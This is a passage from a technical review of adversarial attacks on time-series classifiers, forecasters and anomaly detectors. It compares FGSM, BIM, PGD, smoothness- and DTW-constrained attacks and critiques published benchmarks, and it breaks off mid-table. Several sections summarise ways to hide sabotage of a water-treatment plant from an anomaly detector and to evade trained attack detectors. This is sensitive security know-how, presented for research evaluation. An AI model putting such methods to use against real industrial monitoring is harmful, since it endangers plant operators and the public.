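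The main increase reported in *INTARG*, 2.42 times, is relative to an attack that doesn't select which time steps to perturb, not to clean data. Part of that increase probably comes from selecting steps that are hard to forecast even without an attack. *INTARG* treats a wide interval as a sign of confidence, although it also explains that the interval widens when demand is volatile.

The household results support this explanation. Raising FGSM's budget from 0.05 to 0.15 increased the error under the selective attack from 0.253 to 0.297, but doubled the error under the other attack from 0.117 to 0.237. Extrapolating linearly to a budget of zero gives errors of roughly 0.23 and 0.06 before any attack. Reporting the clean error at the selected steps would show how much the perturbations raised the error.

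An attacker who can predict the system's behaviour can plan the false readings for a whole attack together, instead of choosing them one step at a time. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues study this in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, where the attacker sabotages a water-treatment plant and uses a model of the plant to plan readings that hide the sabotage from an anomaly detector. They used the recorded data itself as this model, then added random sensor noise to the data the detector saw. This favours the attacker, because a real prediction of a sabotaged plant would have errors beyond sensor noise.

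They also tested a simpler attack that runs in real time. The detector predicts the next reading and raises an alarm if the real one differs too much. At each step, the attacker computes that prediction and sends it in place of the real reading. This needs no gradients or knowledge of future readings, but it doesn't prevent alarms on sensors the attacker doesn't control.

### Jagged perturbations

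When the loss gradient has opposite signs at two neighbouring readings, FGSM moves one reading up by $\epsilon$ and the other down by $\epsilon$, adding a jump of $2\epsilon$ between them. On a slowly changing signal such as temperature, many such jumps form a sawtooth pattern. *Time series adversarial attacks* (Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in BIM's perturbations and attributed it to clipping.

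They measure roughness by the average squared change in slope from one step to the next:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t}(x_{t-1} - 2x_t + x_{t+1})^2.$$

A perturbation that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 scores about 0.16. A wave of the same height that repeats every 64 steps scores about 0.0000005, and a constant shift of 0.1 scores zero. All three have the same L-infinity norm, so an ordinary L-infinity budget allows either all of them or none.

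To get smoother perturbations, Pialla and colleagues minimise

$$-\mu\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x), f(x+\delta)\big) + \beta\,\|\delta\|_2 + \lambda \sum_{t} |\delta_{t+1} - \delta_t|.$$

The first term rewards a change in the predicted probabilities, the second penalises the size of the perturbation, and the third penalises differences between neighbouring changes. All three weights are 1. The attack must start from a random perturbation because the gradient of the first term is zero at the clean series.

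The third term heavily penalizes a sawtooth. Over 128 readings, alternating between +0.1 and −0.1 gives a penalty of 25.4, while a single rise from −0.1 to +0.1 gives 0.2. The penalty for that rise is the same whether it takes one step or fifty, so the term still allows an occasional sharp jump.

Adding a smoothness penalty to a sign attack is not enough to make the perturbation smooth, because each sign step still moves every reading up or down by the full $\alpha$. The attacker can use the gradient itself instead of its sign, as Pialla and colleagues do, or average the changes to neighbouring readings after each sign step. Averaging never takes a change outside the budget.

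On the UCR archive, Pialla and colleagues' attack succeeded less often with the smoothness term than without it on almost every data set. With the term, the attack was about as successful as BIM and made smaller changes overall on most data sets. The comparison with BIM doesn't isolate the effect of smoothness, because the two attacks also use different losses.

One reason for this drawback is that classifiers seem especially sensitive to rapid changes. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification*, pushed the SWAP attack's perturbations towards high frequencies by penalising their slow components. Across five networks the success rate rose by at most 1.4 percentage points, but the successful perturbations had L2 norms 30% to 44% smaller. Smoothing the input or adding noise to it before classification lowered the attacks' success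 rates.

A hard limit on the difference between changes at neighbouring time steps would shrink the set of allowed perturbations. A penalty on that difference leaves the set unchanged but makes the attack favour smoother perturbations. Ordinary sign attacks use neither, so their results may overstate the risk in systems that filter out rapid changes before the data reaches the model. A researcher can check this by including the filter in the model and computing gradients through it.

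Limiting the change to a short stretch of the series is another way to make it less noticeable. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025) argues that people notice changes across a whole series more easily than local ones. But a very short change may need to be large. *TSFool* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) shows that changing one value by 37.72% is hard to see in a photograph but obvious in a heartbeat recording.

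### Allowing shifts in time

A small delay can leave a signal looking almost the same and still exceed the budget. For example, moving the peak of the series 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 one step later changes two readings by 1 each, which exceeds a budget of 0.1.

Dynamic time warping (DTW) matches each reading in one series to one or more readings in the other, keeping them in order, and adds up the differences between matched readings. The distance is the smallest total over all possible alignments:

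$$\operatorname{DTW}(X,Z) = \min_{P} \sum_{(i,j) \in P} d(X_i, Z_j).$$

The DTW distance between the two series above is zero, because DTW can match peak to peak and flat stretch to flat stretch. In a multivariate window, all channels share one alignment, so delaying one channel relative to the others still increases the distance.

*Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) proves that a DTW budget allows every perturbation that a squared L2 budget of the same size allows, and others besides. This is because DTW uses the alignment with the smallest total distance, and matching the readings step by step is one of the possible alignments. A DTW budget can also allow delays and stretches that the L-infinity budget of a gradient-sign attack excludes, but a small DTW budget can exclude perturbations that move every reading by $\epsilon$.

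Computing DTW exactly is slow, filling a table of 16,384 cells for a 128-step window, and the best alignment changes as the attack proceeds. Belkhouja and colleagues instead pick one alignment at random and keep it fixed, which involves at most 255 cells. The DTW distance is the smallest total over all alignments, so keeping the fixed alignment's total within the budget keeps the DTW distance within it too. Different random alignments lead to different adversarial examples. The method uses ordinary gradient descent, without a sign step or clipping to $\epsilon$.

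Their case against the L2 norm is based partly on WISDM, a data set of human activities. Some series from different activities were within an L2 distance of 2 of each other, while FGSM and PGD needed a budget of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of series. A perturbation of that size could turn one activity into another, which would make the classifier's new answer correct. This is a real concern, but we can't tell from a few close pairs how often attacks produce such series.

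Wang and colleagues offer a way to check. For a series of class $i$ that the model assigns to class $j$ after the attack, they compare its distance to the centre $m$ of each class, divided by that class's typical spread $s$:

$$C = \frac{\|x_{\text{adv}} - m_i\| / s_i}{\|x_{\text{adv}} - m_j\| / s_j}.$$

A value above 1 means the attacked series is relatively closer to the class the model chose, so the model may not have made a mistake.

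DTW can also allow changes that alter the correct answer. The data sets that Belkhouja and colleagues attack include one on atrial fibrillation, which doctors recognise partly by irregular gaps between heartbeats. Because DTW ignores stretching in time, the DTW distance between a regular and an irregular rhythm may be small. Neither kind of budget is safe for every task, and robustness to one doesn't imply robustness to the other.

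### Hiding from a detector

Instead of choosing a distance, a researcher can train a second model to recognise attacked series and require the attack to fool both. Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, train a detector on clean and attacked series. Whenever its accuracy exceeds 90%, they weaken the attack by 20% and train again, so the detector learns to find smaller changes. They then fix the detector and add it to the objective of an iterative sign attack:

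$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\Big(\nabla_x \big[\mathcal{L}(f(x), y) - w \log D(x)\big]\Big),$$

where $D(x)$ is the detector's estimated probability that the series has been attacked, and $w$ sets how much concealment counts. They measured success as 1 minus the F1 score, a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. Higher values mean that the attack fooled the model more. These are averages over six univariate data sets and four networks:

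| Attack | Classifier fooled | Detector fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative sign attack | 0.861 | 0.239 |
| Pialla and colleagues' smooth attack | 0.618 | 0.641 |
| Sign attack with the detector term | 0.744 | 0.878 |
| Sign attack with a harmonic mean of the two terms | 0.819 | 0.800 |

The detector term makes the attack much harder to detect and only somewhat less damaging. But the attack is optimized to fool the same detector used to evaluate it, an advantage the smooth attack doesn't have. A new detector trained on the concealed attacks might catch far more of them, so 0.878 is optimistic for the attacker.

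The detector also replaces the usual perturbation budget, as the printed update has no clipping. Sokerin and colleagues tried step sizes from 0.005 to 0.05, so forty steps could move a reading by up to 0.2 at the smallest step size and 2 at the largest. The set of allowed perturbations therefore has a different shape, which depends on what the detector has learned to detect. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) also aim to evade a detector, but they do so by following the series' trend and attacking only selected intervals.

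### Sensors the attacker can't reach

An attacker may control only some of the sensors. The usual way to represent this is a mask, with $m_d = 1$ for each channel the attacker can alter and $m_d = 0$ for the rest:

$$\delta_{d,t} \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\delta_{d,t} + \alpha\, m_d \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_{d,t})\big).$$

A random start needs the same mask, or it will change sensors the attacker can't reach. In the earlier window with two channels and three steps, the absolute slopes added up to 1.2 for channel 1 and 1.05 for channel 2, so an attacker who controls only channel 2 keeps 47% of FGSM's predicted gain.

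A mask shrinks the set of allowed perturbations if $\epsilon$ stays the same. But an attacker who controls a sensor's data link can send any value, so a small $\epsilon$ makes little sense for that channel. Zizzo and colleagues limit how many sensors the attacker controls, but not the size of the changes. This allows far larger perturbations than an ordinary budget does, but only on a few channels.

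The procedure for choosing sensors starts with the one that causes the strongest alarm and computes false readings for it. If an alarm remains, the procedure adds the sensor with the strongest remaining alarm and repeats. When all the alarms have gone, it tries removing the earlier choices one at a time.

The detector was an LSTM trained on data from a small water-treatment plant. When it monitored 12 continuous sensors, the method hid 23 of the 24 sabotage attempts that the detector had caught, and the attacker controlled an average of 2.87 sensors. When it monitored 26 sensors and actuators, the method hid 27 of 29, with an average of 3.74. The attacker aimed for 90% or 95% of the alarm threshold to leave a margin, but unpredictable sensor noise still caused all three failures.

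Fixed gradient steps worked badly here. The detector predicts each reading from the earlier ones, so a false reading changes both the later predictions and the value that the detector compares with its prediction. Zizzo and colleagues computed the gradient with the observed values held fixed, and found that following it could raise the alarm score. They solved this with an optimiser that searches for a suitable step size each time. Including the observed values in the gradient would also help, because small enough steps would then lower the score.

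### Relations between channels

Sensors often measure related quantities, so changing one reading may make it inconsistent with another. Zizzo and colleagues give the example of a tank whose water level changes suddenly during an attack. If the attacker keeps reporting the old level, this still triggers an alarm, because it doesn't match the rest of the plant.

In their tests, replaying normal readings from an earlier day required control of 10.26 of the 26 sensors and actuators on average, compared with 3.74 for their own method. When the attacker could replace only continuous readings, replay hid just two attacks, because the normal sensor readings contradicted the real pump and valve states that the detector still received.

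Some physical relations between sensors are simple enough to write into the attack. Suppose a tank has a floor area of 2 m², so adding 0.1 m³ of water raises the level by 0.05 m. If the attacker raises the reported inflow by 0.01 m³ at each of 50 steps, the reported level must end up 0.25 m higher. With a budget of 0.05 m on the level, the attacker can do this for only 10 steps. Alternating between +0.01 and −0.01 m³ shifts the level by no more than 0.005 m, but produces jagged noise that a smoothness condition rules out. Requiring both smoothness and consistency between inflow and level therefore restricts the attack far more than either condition does alone.

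A linear relation like this one requires $A\delta = 0$, where the matrix $A$ holds the relation's coefficients. The sign of the gradient is then no longer the best step, because it treats every reading separately. The best step for a linear loss is the solution of

$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_{d,t} g_{d,t}\,\delta_{d,t} \quad \text{subject to} \quad A\delta = 0,\ \ |\delta_{d,t}| \le \epsilon_d,$$

which standard linear-programming software can find.

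Other relations are not linear. *Security and Robustness of Time-Series Machine Learning* (2025) describes a method that generates accelerometer data while preserving the total acceleration across the three axes, because turning the sensor changes the reading on each axis but not the total. Suppose the axes read 0.6, 0 and 0.8 g, for a total of 1 g. If FGSM raises each by 0.1 g, the total becomes 1.14 g. Scaling the readings back to a total of 1 g gives about 0.61, 0.09 and 0.79 g. This removes most of the perturbation and leaves the third axis below its original value, although FGSM had raised it.

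Exact relations like these shrink the allowed set, often drastically, but not every attack has to obey them. Someone who shakes a phone or opens a valve is bound by the laws of physics, so results from unrestricted attacks overstate what that person could do. Someone who edits the digital readings can violate the relations freely, and the model may still make the error. The relations then protect the system only if it checks whether the readings agree.

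## Attack strength measured on time-series classifiers

When researchers attack a time-series classifier with its own gradients, iterative attacks usually cause more errors than FGSM. The order can reverse when they apply the same perturbations to a different classifier. Most of these experiments use univariate data, and several give the attacks unequal budgets.

### Measures of damage

Suppose a classifier labels $C$ of $N$ test windows correctly, and an attack turns $B$ of those into errors. The attack may also turn $R$ of the original errors into correct answers, especially if the attacker used the predicted class as the label.

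Suppose a two-class classifier labels 80 of 100 windows correctly before an attack. Attack 1 makes it mislabel 40 of those 80 and corrects none of the other 20. Attack 2 makes it mislabel 45 of the 80 and corrects 15 of the other 20.

| Measure | Formula | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | $(C-B+R)/N$ | 40% | 50% | 1 |
| Drop in accuracy | $(B-R)/N$ | 40 points | 30 points | 1 |
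| Relative drop | $(B-R)/C$ | 50% | 37.5% | 1 |
| Success rate among correct windows | $B/C$ | 50% | 56% | 2 |
| Fooling rate (predictions changed) | $(B+R)/N$ | 40% | 60% | 2 |

If no attack corrects a window that the classifier originally got wrong, the relative drop in accuracy equals the success rate, and all five measures rank the attacks the same way. With more than two classes, the fooling rate also counts windows whose prediction changes from one wrong class to another.

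Another measure is the smallest epsilon at which an attack succeeds on each window, usually summarised by the median. This can also rank attacks differently from the success rate at a fixed budget. If one attack needs 0.02 on 60% of windows and 0.3 on the rest, its median is 0.02. An attack that needs 0.08 on every window has a median four times as large, but at $\epsilon = 0.1$ it succeeds on every window, while the first succeeds on only 60%. FGSM can succeed at a small epsilon and fail at a larger one, so a binary search over epsilon may miss the smallest successful value.

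### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A comparison of two attacks should use the same trained model, test windows, data scaling, epsilon, loss and labels for both. If FGSM uses true labels and BIM uses predicted ones, part of the difference in accuracy comes from the labels.

The researcher then has to choose between giving every attack the same number of gradients and running each iterative attack until its loss stops rising. The first option shows which attack does the most damage with limited computation. With 100 gradients per window, BIM can take 100 steps and PGD can make five runs of 20. FGSM needs only one gradient, but it can use the other 99 by repeating its single step from different random points and keeping the result with the highest loss. The second option shows how much damage each iterative attack can do when computation is plentiful.

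A comparison of one-step FGSM with 100-step BIM can help someone choose between those two configurations. But if BIM is stronger, the comparison doesn't show how much of its advantage would remain with ten steps.

### ResNet on 85 univariate data sets

The first large comparison on time series came from Ismail Fawaz and colleagues in 2019. They trained a ResNet, a convolutional network with nine convolutional layers, on each of the 85 univariate data sets then in the UCR archive. They attacked the test series with $\epsilon = 0.1$:

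| Data set | What the classes are | Drop under FGSM | Drop under BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 85 | | 43.2% | 56.89% |
| FordA | Engine symptom present or absent | 57.9% | 70.2% |
| Beef | Pure beef or one of several adulterated kinds | 56.7% | 66.7% |
| SmallKitchenAppliances | Kettle, microwave or toaster | 38.4% | 57% |

These appear to be percentage points, not relative drops, because the Beef test set has 30 series and its two figures are exactly 17/30 and 20/30.

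Both attacks lowered accuracy on every data set except DiatomSizeReduction, the smallest in the archive, where the network's accuracy was only 30% before the attacks. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test checked whether BIM's lead was consistent across data sets. The test ranks the differences between the two attacks by size, then compares the total rank of those favouring each attack. The p-value was at most $10^{-15}$, so BIM's lead is very unlikely to be due to chance.

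The test doesn't separate the method from its settings. BIM probably took ten steps, the CleverHans default, so it used ten gradients to FGSM's one. The attacks also didn't use the test labels, so they could correct some of the network's original errors. A stronger attack would tend to correct more of them, so the drop in accuracy may understate BIM's advantage over FGSM.

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues varied $\epsilon$ on FordA, where each series has 500 measurements of engine noise. As $\epsilon$ grew, BIM brought accuracy almost to zero, while FGSM stopped fooling the network at larger values. They suggest that FGSM adds the full $\epsilon$ to points where it may not help. That can't be the whole explanation, because changes that merely don't help would not undo the damage done at a smaller $\epsilon$, whereas overshooting can.

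Both attacks needed a budget of at least 0.3 to work well on ItalyPowerDemand, which has the shortest series. Testing only at the standard value of 0.1 would make the model look robust.

### Self-supervised models on 128 univariate data sets

Kroll's bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification* (2025), tested three models that learn from unlabelled series. In each, an encoder turns a series into a list of numbers, which a support vector machine then classifies. Kroll attacked the models with $\epsilon = 0.1$ on all 128 data sets of the enlarged UCR archive, running each combination once.

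The thesis also includes two attacks that don't use the target's gradients. Transferred PGD computes its perturbations on a surrogate trained on separate data. Differential evolution, a search method that combines and mutates candidate solutions, looks for a single perturbation to add to every series in a data set. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | Clean accuracy | FGSM | BIM | PGD | Strongest transferred PGD | Differential evolution |
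|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series2Vec | 72.4% | 8.1 | 15.9 | 20.5 | 10.9 | 21.6 |
| TS2Vec | 76.7% | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| TS-TCC | 68.6% | 7.8 | 5.4 | 13.5 | 14.1 | 7.3 |

Kroll writes that attack strength rises from FGSM to BIM to PGD on all three models, but that order is clear only on Series2Vec. On TS-TCC, BIM did the least damage of all the attacks, though its average rank across data sets wasn't significantly different from FGSM's.

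The three white-box attacks are so close on TS2Vec that the choice of measure reverses their order. BIM has the highest average relative drop at 7.43%, followed by FGSM at 7.42% and PGD at 7.31%. Ranking the attacks on each data set and averaging the ranks puts PGD first and BIM last. The differences in rank are far too small to be significant, so neither order means much.

The table also suggests that the white-box attacks were not working properly. A transferred perturbation stays within the same budget, so the best possible white-box attack must do at least as much damage. But transferred PGD slightly beat white-box PGD on two of the three models, and on Series2Vec one perturbation shared by a whole data set beat perturbations computed for each series. The margins are small, but a white-box attack should normally have a large advantage over both transferred and shared perturbations.

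Kroll suggests that TS-TCC's gradients may be misleading, which would explain why its own gradients helped the attacks so little. The attack settings may also explain this, but Kroll doesn't report the step size, the number of steps or how the attacks obtained gradients through the support vector machine. TS2Vec's relative drop of about 8% at most is therefore weak evidence of its robustness.

### Fooling rates on three univariate data sets

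*GENADA* compares FGSM and ten-step iterative FGSM (BIM) with its own trained generators on three univariate, two-class data sets from the UCR archive. PowerCons records household power use, GunPoint records hand movements and Strawberry contains food spectra. The budgets ranged from 0.3 to 0.4, three to four times the value in the two large benchmarks. The following percentages are fooling rates, so they don't show accuracy under attack:

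| Data set | Classifier | FGSM | BIM | One-pass generator | Repeated generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | LSTM | 36.1 | 11.3 | 18.5 | 67.4 |
| PowerCons | PatchTST (transformer) | 38.2 | 67.4 | 66.1 | 57.2 |
| PowerCons | ResCNN (convolutional) | 38.2 | 88.7 | 45.6 | 74.4 |
| GunPoint | LSTM | 53.3 | 82.0 | 71.3 | 77.3 |
| GunPoint | PatchTST | 87.6 | 96.9 | 77.3 | 90.7 |
| GunPoint | ResCNN | 6.4 | 98.9 | 87.3 | 77.3 |
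| Strawberry | LSTM | 82.4 | 87.3 | 78.9 | 75.7 |
| Strawberry | PatchTST | 62.9 | 89.3 | 95.1 | 90.0 |
| Strawberry | ResCNN | 22.7 | 96.9 | 97.3 | 53.0 |

BIM averages 79.9% and FGSM 47.5%. At budgets this large, overshooting is a plausible reason for FGSM's very low rate on GunPoint with ResCNN.

FGSM beat BIM only on PowerCons with the LSTM. The repeated generator changed 67.4% of predictions in that case, so harmful perturbations did exist. Unless the generator and BIM used very different budgets within the stated range, BIM failed to find these perturbations, and its low score is a poor measure of the LSTM's robustness.

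This comparison favors the generators because each generator figure is the best result from several architectures, whereas no comparable selection was made for BIM.

*GENADA* presents running times only in a plot, where the trained generators are the fastest. They need no gradients to attack a series, while FGSM needs one and BIM needs ten. But the time to generate a perturbation excludes the generator's training, which took up to 200 passes through the data, so a generator saves computation only if the attacker uses it on enough series.

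### Machinery faults from one vibration channel

Chen and Yan tested attacks on classifiers that distinguish nine bearing faults from normal operation. Each input is 2,048 readings from a single accelerometer. All six classifiers were more than 99% accurate before the attacks, so the success rates for untargeted attacks are nearly the same whether we count all signals or only those classified correctly beforehand.

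What they call PGD starts from the clean signal, like BIM. The last column converts their measure of perturbation energy into a ratio:

| Classifier | FGSM success | PGD success | PGD's energy divided by FGSM's |
|---|---|---|---|
| WDCNN | 97.50% | 99.90% | 9.8 |
| LeNet | 79.95% | 99.95% | 11.5 |
| Residual network | 92.25% | 95.20% | 12.9 |
| AlexNet | 65.80% | 96.40% | 5.2 |
| One-dimensional CNN | 85.55% | 94.25% | 10.7 |
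| Bidirectional LSTM | 81.45% | 92.15% | 11.2 |

The iterative attack succeeds more often than FGSM on every classifier, but its changes have ten times the energy, which makes them about 3.2 times as large on a typical reading. FGSM might have matched some of these success rates with a larger epsilon, or it might have overshot, so the experiment can't show how much recomputing the gradient helped.

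The targeted results are less consistent. On AlexNet, the iterative attack moved 96.5% of signals into the chosen class, compared with 12.75% for FGSM. On the one-dimensional CNN, it moved 0%, compared with 19.45% for FGSM, despite using about five times the energy. A well-tuned iterative attack with a larger allowance should not do worse than a single step, so the 0% result suggests a problem with the attack's settings or code.

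### Classifiers that read several channels

Recent multichannel studies often include gradient-sign attacks without comparing their strength. *ReLATE* (Kocal, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) tested nine attacks against 14 kinds of network on seven activity-recognition data sets with 3 to 24 channels, all from the UEA archive, the multivariate counterpart of UCR. The aim was to choose a robust network for new data without training all 14. The paper plots individual success rates only for DeepFool, C&W and Boundary Attack, so these results don't rank FGSM against BIM.

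A follow-up paper, *ReLATE+* (Kocal, Gungor and colleagues, 2025), used seven attacks on six UEA data sets, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ for attacks that have that setting. It adds a detector that checks for unusual frequencies. On every data set, the detector flagged at least 90% of windows perturbed by FGSM, BIM, BIM's momentum variant or Auto-PGD. An attack can therefore succeed often at a fixed epsilon and still be easy to detect. On NATOPS, a set of hand-signal recordings with 24 channels, the detector flagged only 15.6% of windows perturbed by DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error. It also wrongly flagged every clean window in BasicMotions.

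Small test sets make it hard to rank attacks on these data. BasicMotions has 40 test windows, so each window changes an attack's success rate by 2.5 percentage points. Suppose attack A alone breaks six windows, attack B alone breaks two, and both have the same result on the other 32. A leads by ten points, but if the attacks were equally strong, a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time. Researchers should report both success rates and the number of windows that each attack alone breaks.

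PGD's success rate varies greatly between data sets. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, which studies attacks on a classifier and the explanation of its output together, PGD succeeded on 74.5% of windows from a synthetic multivariate data set, 94.6% of electrocardiogram recordings, and about 50% of samples from a synthetic univariate set.

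An older study by Sah and Ghasemzadeh compared FGSM and BIM on multichannel data. They trained convolutional networks on raw windows from a three-axis accelerometer, with 128 readings per axis, scaled from −1 to 1. On the network trained with the UCI phone data, FGSM succeeded on 74.09% of windows at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and BIM on 86.91%. On a network trained with Daily Log, recorded during people's ordinary routines, the rates were 69.53% and 91.92%. BIM also succeeded more often than FGSM at all three larger values of $\epsilon$ on both networks.

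Galib and Bashyal found the opposite of the usual ranking in their univariate eye-state experiment, probably because of its settings. The wearable results support the usual ranking on multichannel data, but they come from only two convolutional networks and three acceleration channels.

### Transfer across people and body positions

Sah and Ghasemzadeh also tested whether perturbations computed on one wearable system would fool another. They define success as the share of attacked windows that the target system misclassifies. A network trained on ankle data classified only 18.75% of clean chest windows correctly, so its success rate under this definition would be about 81% without any attack. They report only 0% to 40% for attacks from chest to ankle, so they must have counted something else. They may have counted only windows that the target classified correctly before the attack, or only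 predictions that changed. If they counted only correctly classified windows, the ankle result describes less than a fifth of the windows.

Transfer between people was tested with two networks, one trained on half the volunteers and the other on the rest. Untargeted attacks transferred well on the UCI data and on MHEALTH, which has recordings from the chest, right wrist and left ankle. They transferred less well on Daily Log, where the network trained on one group was only 25.28% accurate on the other. Targeted attacks did not transfer on any of the three data sets, evidently because two networks are much more likely to both misclassify an altered input than to give it the same wrong label.

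For body positions, they used three pairs from MHEALTH:

| Source and target | Untargeted success on the target | Targeted success on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Chest to left ankle | 0% to 40% | Almost 0% |
| Right wrist to chest | Up to more than 90% | Up to 80% |
| Left ankle to right wrist | Up to 98% | 0% |

They conclude that attacks transfer better between sensors that are close together. The targeted results fit this, but the untargeted ones don't, since transfer from ankle to wrist was among the best. They tested each pair in only one direction, so differences in transfer may come from the source or target network rather than the distance between sensors. The highest figures are also maxima over several attacks and budgets, and the largest budget, 0.9, lets a reading move by 45% of the full range.

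### Why the strongest attack may not transfer best

BIM beat FGSM on the source network in the wearable experiments, but FGSM usually transferred better. These are the success rates, in percent, for perturbations computed on the Daily Log network and then applied to the UCI network:

| $\epsilon$ | FGSM on source | BIM on source | FGSM on target | BIM on target | Momentum BIM on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
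| 0.1 | 69.53 | 91.92 | 11.80 | 7.08 | 8.51 |
| 0.25 | 91.92 | 99.48 | 27.88 | 13.75 | 20.32 |
| 0.5 | 94.42 | 99.48 | 51.20 | 33.43 | 41.32 |
| 0.9 | 90.84 | 99.48 | 82.52 | 55.09 | 74.73 |

When perturbations from the UCI network were used to attack the MHEALTH network, FGSM again beat BIM at every budget except 0.1, where both succeeded on fewer than 0.2% of windows.

The six-reading window used earlier to compare FGSM and BIM shows how this can happen. On the source model, raising the first reading of channel 1 reduced the benefit of raising the third. BIM therefore returned the third reading to its clean value and raised the loss by 0.215, compared with 0.205 for FGSM. If the target model has the same initial slopes but no such interaction between readings, the FGSM perturbation raises its loss by the full linear sum, 0.225. The BIM perturbation raises it by only 0.215, because it leaves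 the third reading unchanged.

An iterative attack adapts to details of the source model that the target may not share. Momentum reduces this adaptation by averaging the directions of several steps, and the momentum variant transfers better than ordinary BIM at every budget in the table.

The size of the perturbation matters too. FGSM moves nearly every reading by the full $\epsilon$, whereas BIM can move some by less. In their experiments on computed statistics, Sah and Ghasemzadeh gave BIM 50 steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.5, so a value reached the bound only if every step moved it in the same direction. If their BIM steps also added up to exactly $\epsilon$ on raw windows, part of FGSM's advantage in transfer may come from larger changes. Giving BIM more or larger steps, or comparing the attacks at equal L2 norms, would separate the two explanations.

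The C&W attack is an extreme case, succeeding on 100% of windows on the Daily Log network and on about 6% or fewer on the UCI network. It is designed to find a perturbation just large enough to fool the source network, and a change that barely crosses one model's decision boundary often doesn't cross another's.

BIM can still transfer better when the models are similar. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues applied perturbations computed on ResNet to a fully convolutional network trained on the same data. Accuracy fell by 38.2% under FGSM and 42.8% under BIM, a significant difference across the 85 data sets. BIM's lead shrank from 13.7 points on ResNet to 4.6 on the second network, because BIM kept about 75% of its original effect and FGSM kept about 88%.

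*RES-HD* gives further evidence that attacks transfer better between similar models. It computed perturbations on WDCNN, a convolutional classifier for univariate bearing vibrations, and applied them to other networks. The score is clean accuracy divided by accuracy under attack, averaged over four attacks, so a score of 2 means that accuracy halved if every attack had the same effect. On data from the motor's drive end, three hybrid networks that contained a WDCNN path scored 2.30 to 2.77. Simplified versions without that path scored 1.54 to 1.59, close to the 1.42 and 1.52 of purely recurrent networks.

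One very successful attack can inflate an average of ratios. If clean accuracy is 96% and four attacks reduce it to 48%, 48%, 48% and 6%, the ratios of clean accuracy to accuracy under attack average 5.5, but dividing 96% by the average accuracy under attack gives 2.6. The large difference between networks with and without the WDCNN path also appeared on fan-end data. The averages don't show whether FGSM or BIM transferred better.

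## Attack strength measured on forecasters and anomaly detectors

In most published comparisons at equal budgets, iterative attacks raise a forecaster's error or a detector's score more than FGSM does. Their absolute strength is much harder to measure. A forecast has no label to flip, so researchers report how much the error grew, which depends on the model's accuracy before the attack. An attack changes a detector's alarms only if it moves the score across a threshold, which a large change may fail to do and a small one may do on every window.

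### Measuring damage to a forecast

Most studies report the percentage rise in root mean squared error (RMSE). Krishan and colleagues attacked an LSTM that forecasts household electricity use on a scale from 0 to 1. FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.2$ raised its RMSE from 0.0764 to 0.3039, an increase of 0.2275, or 298%. They also trained a version that looked back 15 days and had an RMSE of 0.5490 before any attack. The same absolute increase would be 41% for that model, so the worse forecaster would look seven times as robust by this measure.

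The percentage increase is even larger for mean squared error. In the first case, RMSE grows 3.98-fold, so mean squared error grows 15.8-fold, a rise of about 1,480%.

The attacker's choice of label affects the figure too. Suppose a forecast is always wrong by 1 kW, half the time too high and half the time too low. An attacker who uses the true outcome as the label always pushes the forecast further from it. An attacker who uses the model's own forecast doesn't know on which side the outcome lies, so about half the pushes go towards it:

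| Attack moves the forecast by | True label: rise in either measure | Own forecast: rise in mean absolute error | Own forecast: rise in RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 kW | 50% | 0% | 12% |
| 1 kW | 100% | 0% | 41% |
| 2 kW | 200% | 100% | 124% |

When an attack uses the model's own forecast as the label, the mean absolute error doesn't rise until the attack moves the forecast by more than the model's usual error.

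Averaging over a long horizon can make an attack look weaker. If an attack shifts the first 6 hours of a 24-hour forecast by 0.4 kW and leaves the rest unchanged, the root mean square shift is 0.4 kW over those 6 hours but 0.2 kW over the whole day. Clean errors also tend to grow with the horizon, which further reduces the attack's effect as a percentage of clean error.

### Random noise as a baseline

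A rise in error under attack may only mean that the model is sensitive to any disturbance. To check, a researcher can measure the error under random noise of the same size. The closest match to FGSM moves every reading by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random, which gives the same L-infinity and L2 norms.

Let $h_{d,t}$ be the slope of the forecast with respect to each reading. If the forecast responds linearly, then

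$$\text{shift under FGSM} = \epsilon \sum_{d,t} |h_{d,t}|, \qquad \text{typical shift under random signs} = \epsilon \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{d,t} h_{d,t}^2}.$$

When all $n$ slopes have the same size, FGSM moves the forecast $\sqrt{n}$ times as far as noise does. This factor is 28 for a phone window of 768 readings but only 2.6 for a window of seven. Unequal slopes narrow the gap, so the effect of noise can be comparable to that of FGSM on small inputs.

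Heinrich and colleagues report a noise test in their wind power study, as do Telila, Senevirathne and colleagues (2025) in *Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*. Mode and Hoque, Krishan and colleagues, Tariq and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and *INTARG* do not report one.

### Household power and share prices

In 2020 Mode and Hoque attacked three kinds of network on two data sets. One task was to predict a household's power use for the next hour from 14 hours of seven variables, and the other was to predict Google's opening share price from 60 days of prices and trading volumes. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, RMSE rose by these percentages:

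| Data | Network | FGSM | BIM | BIM divided by FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household power | CNN | 19.9% | 25.9% | 1.3 |
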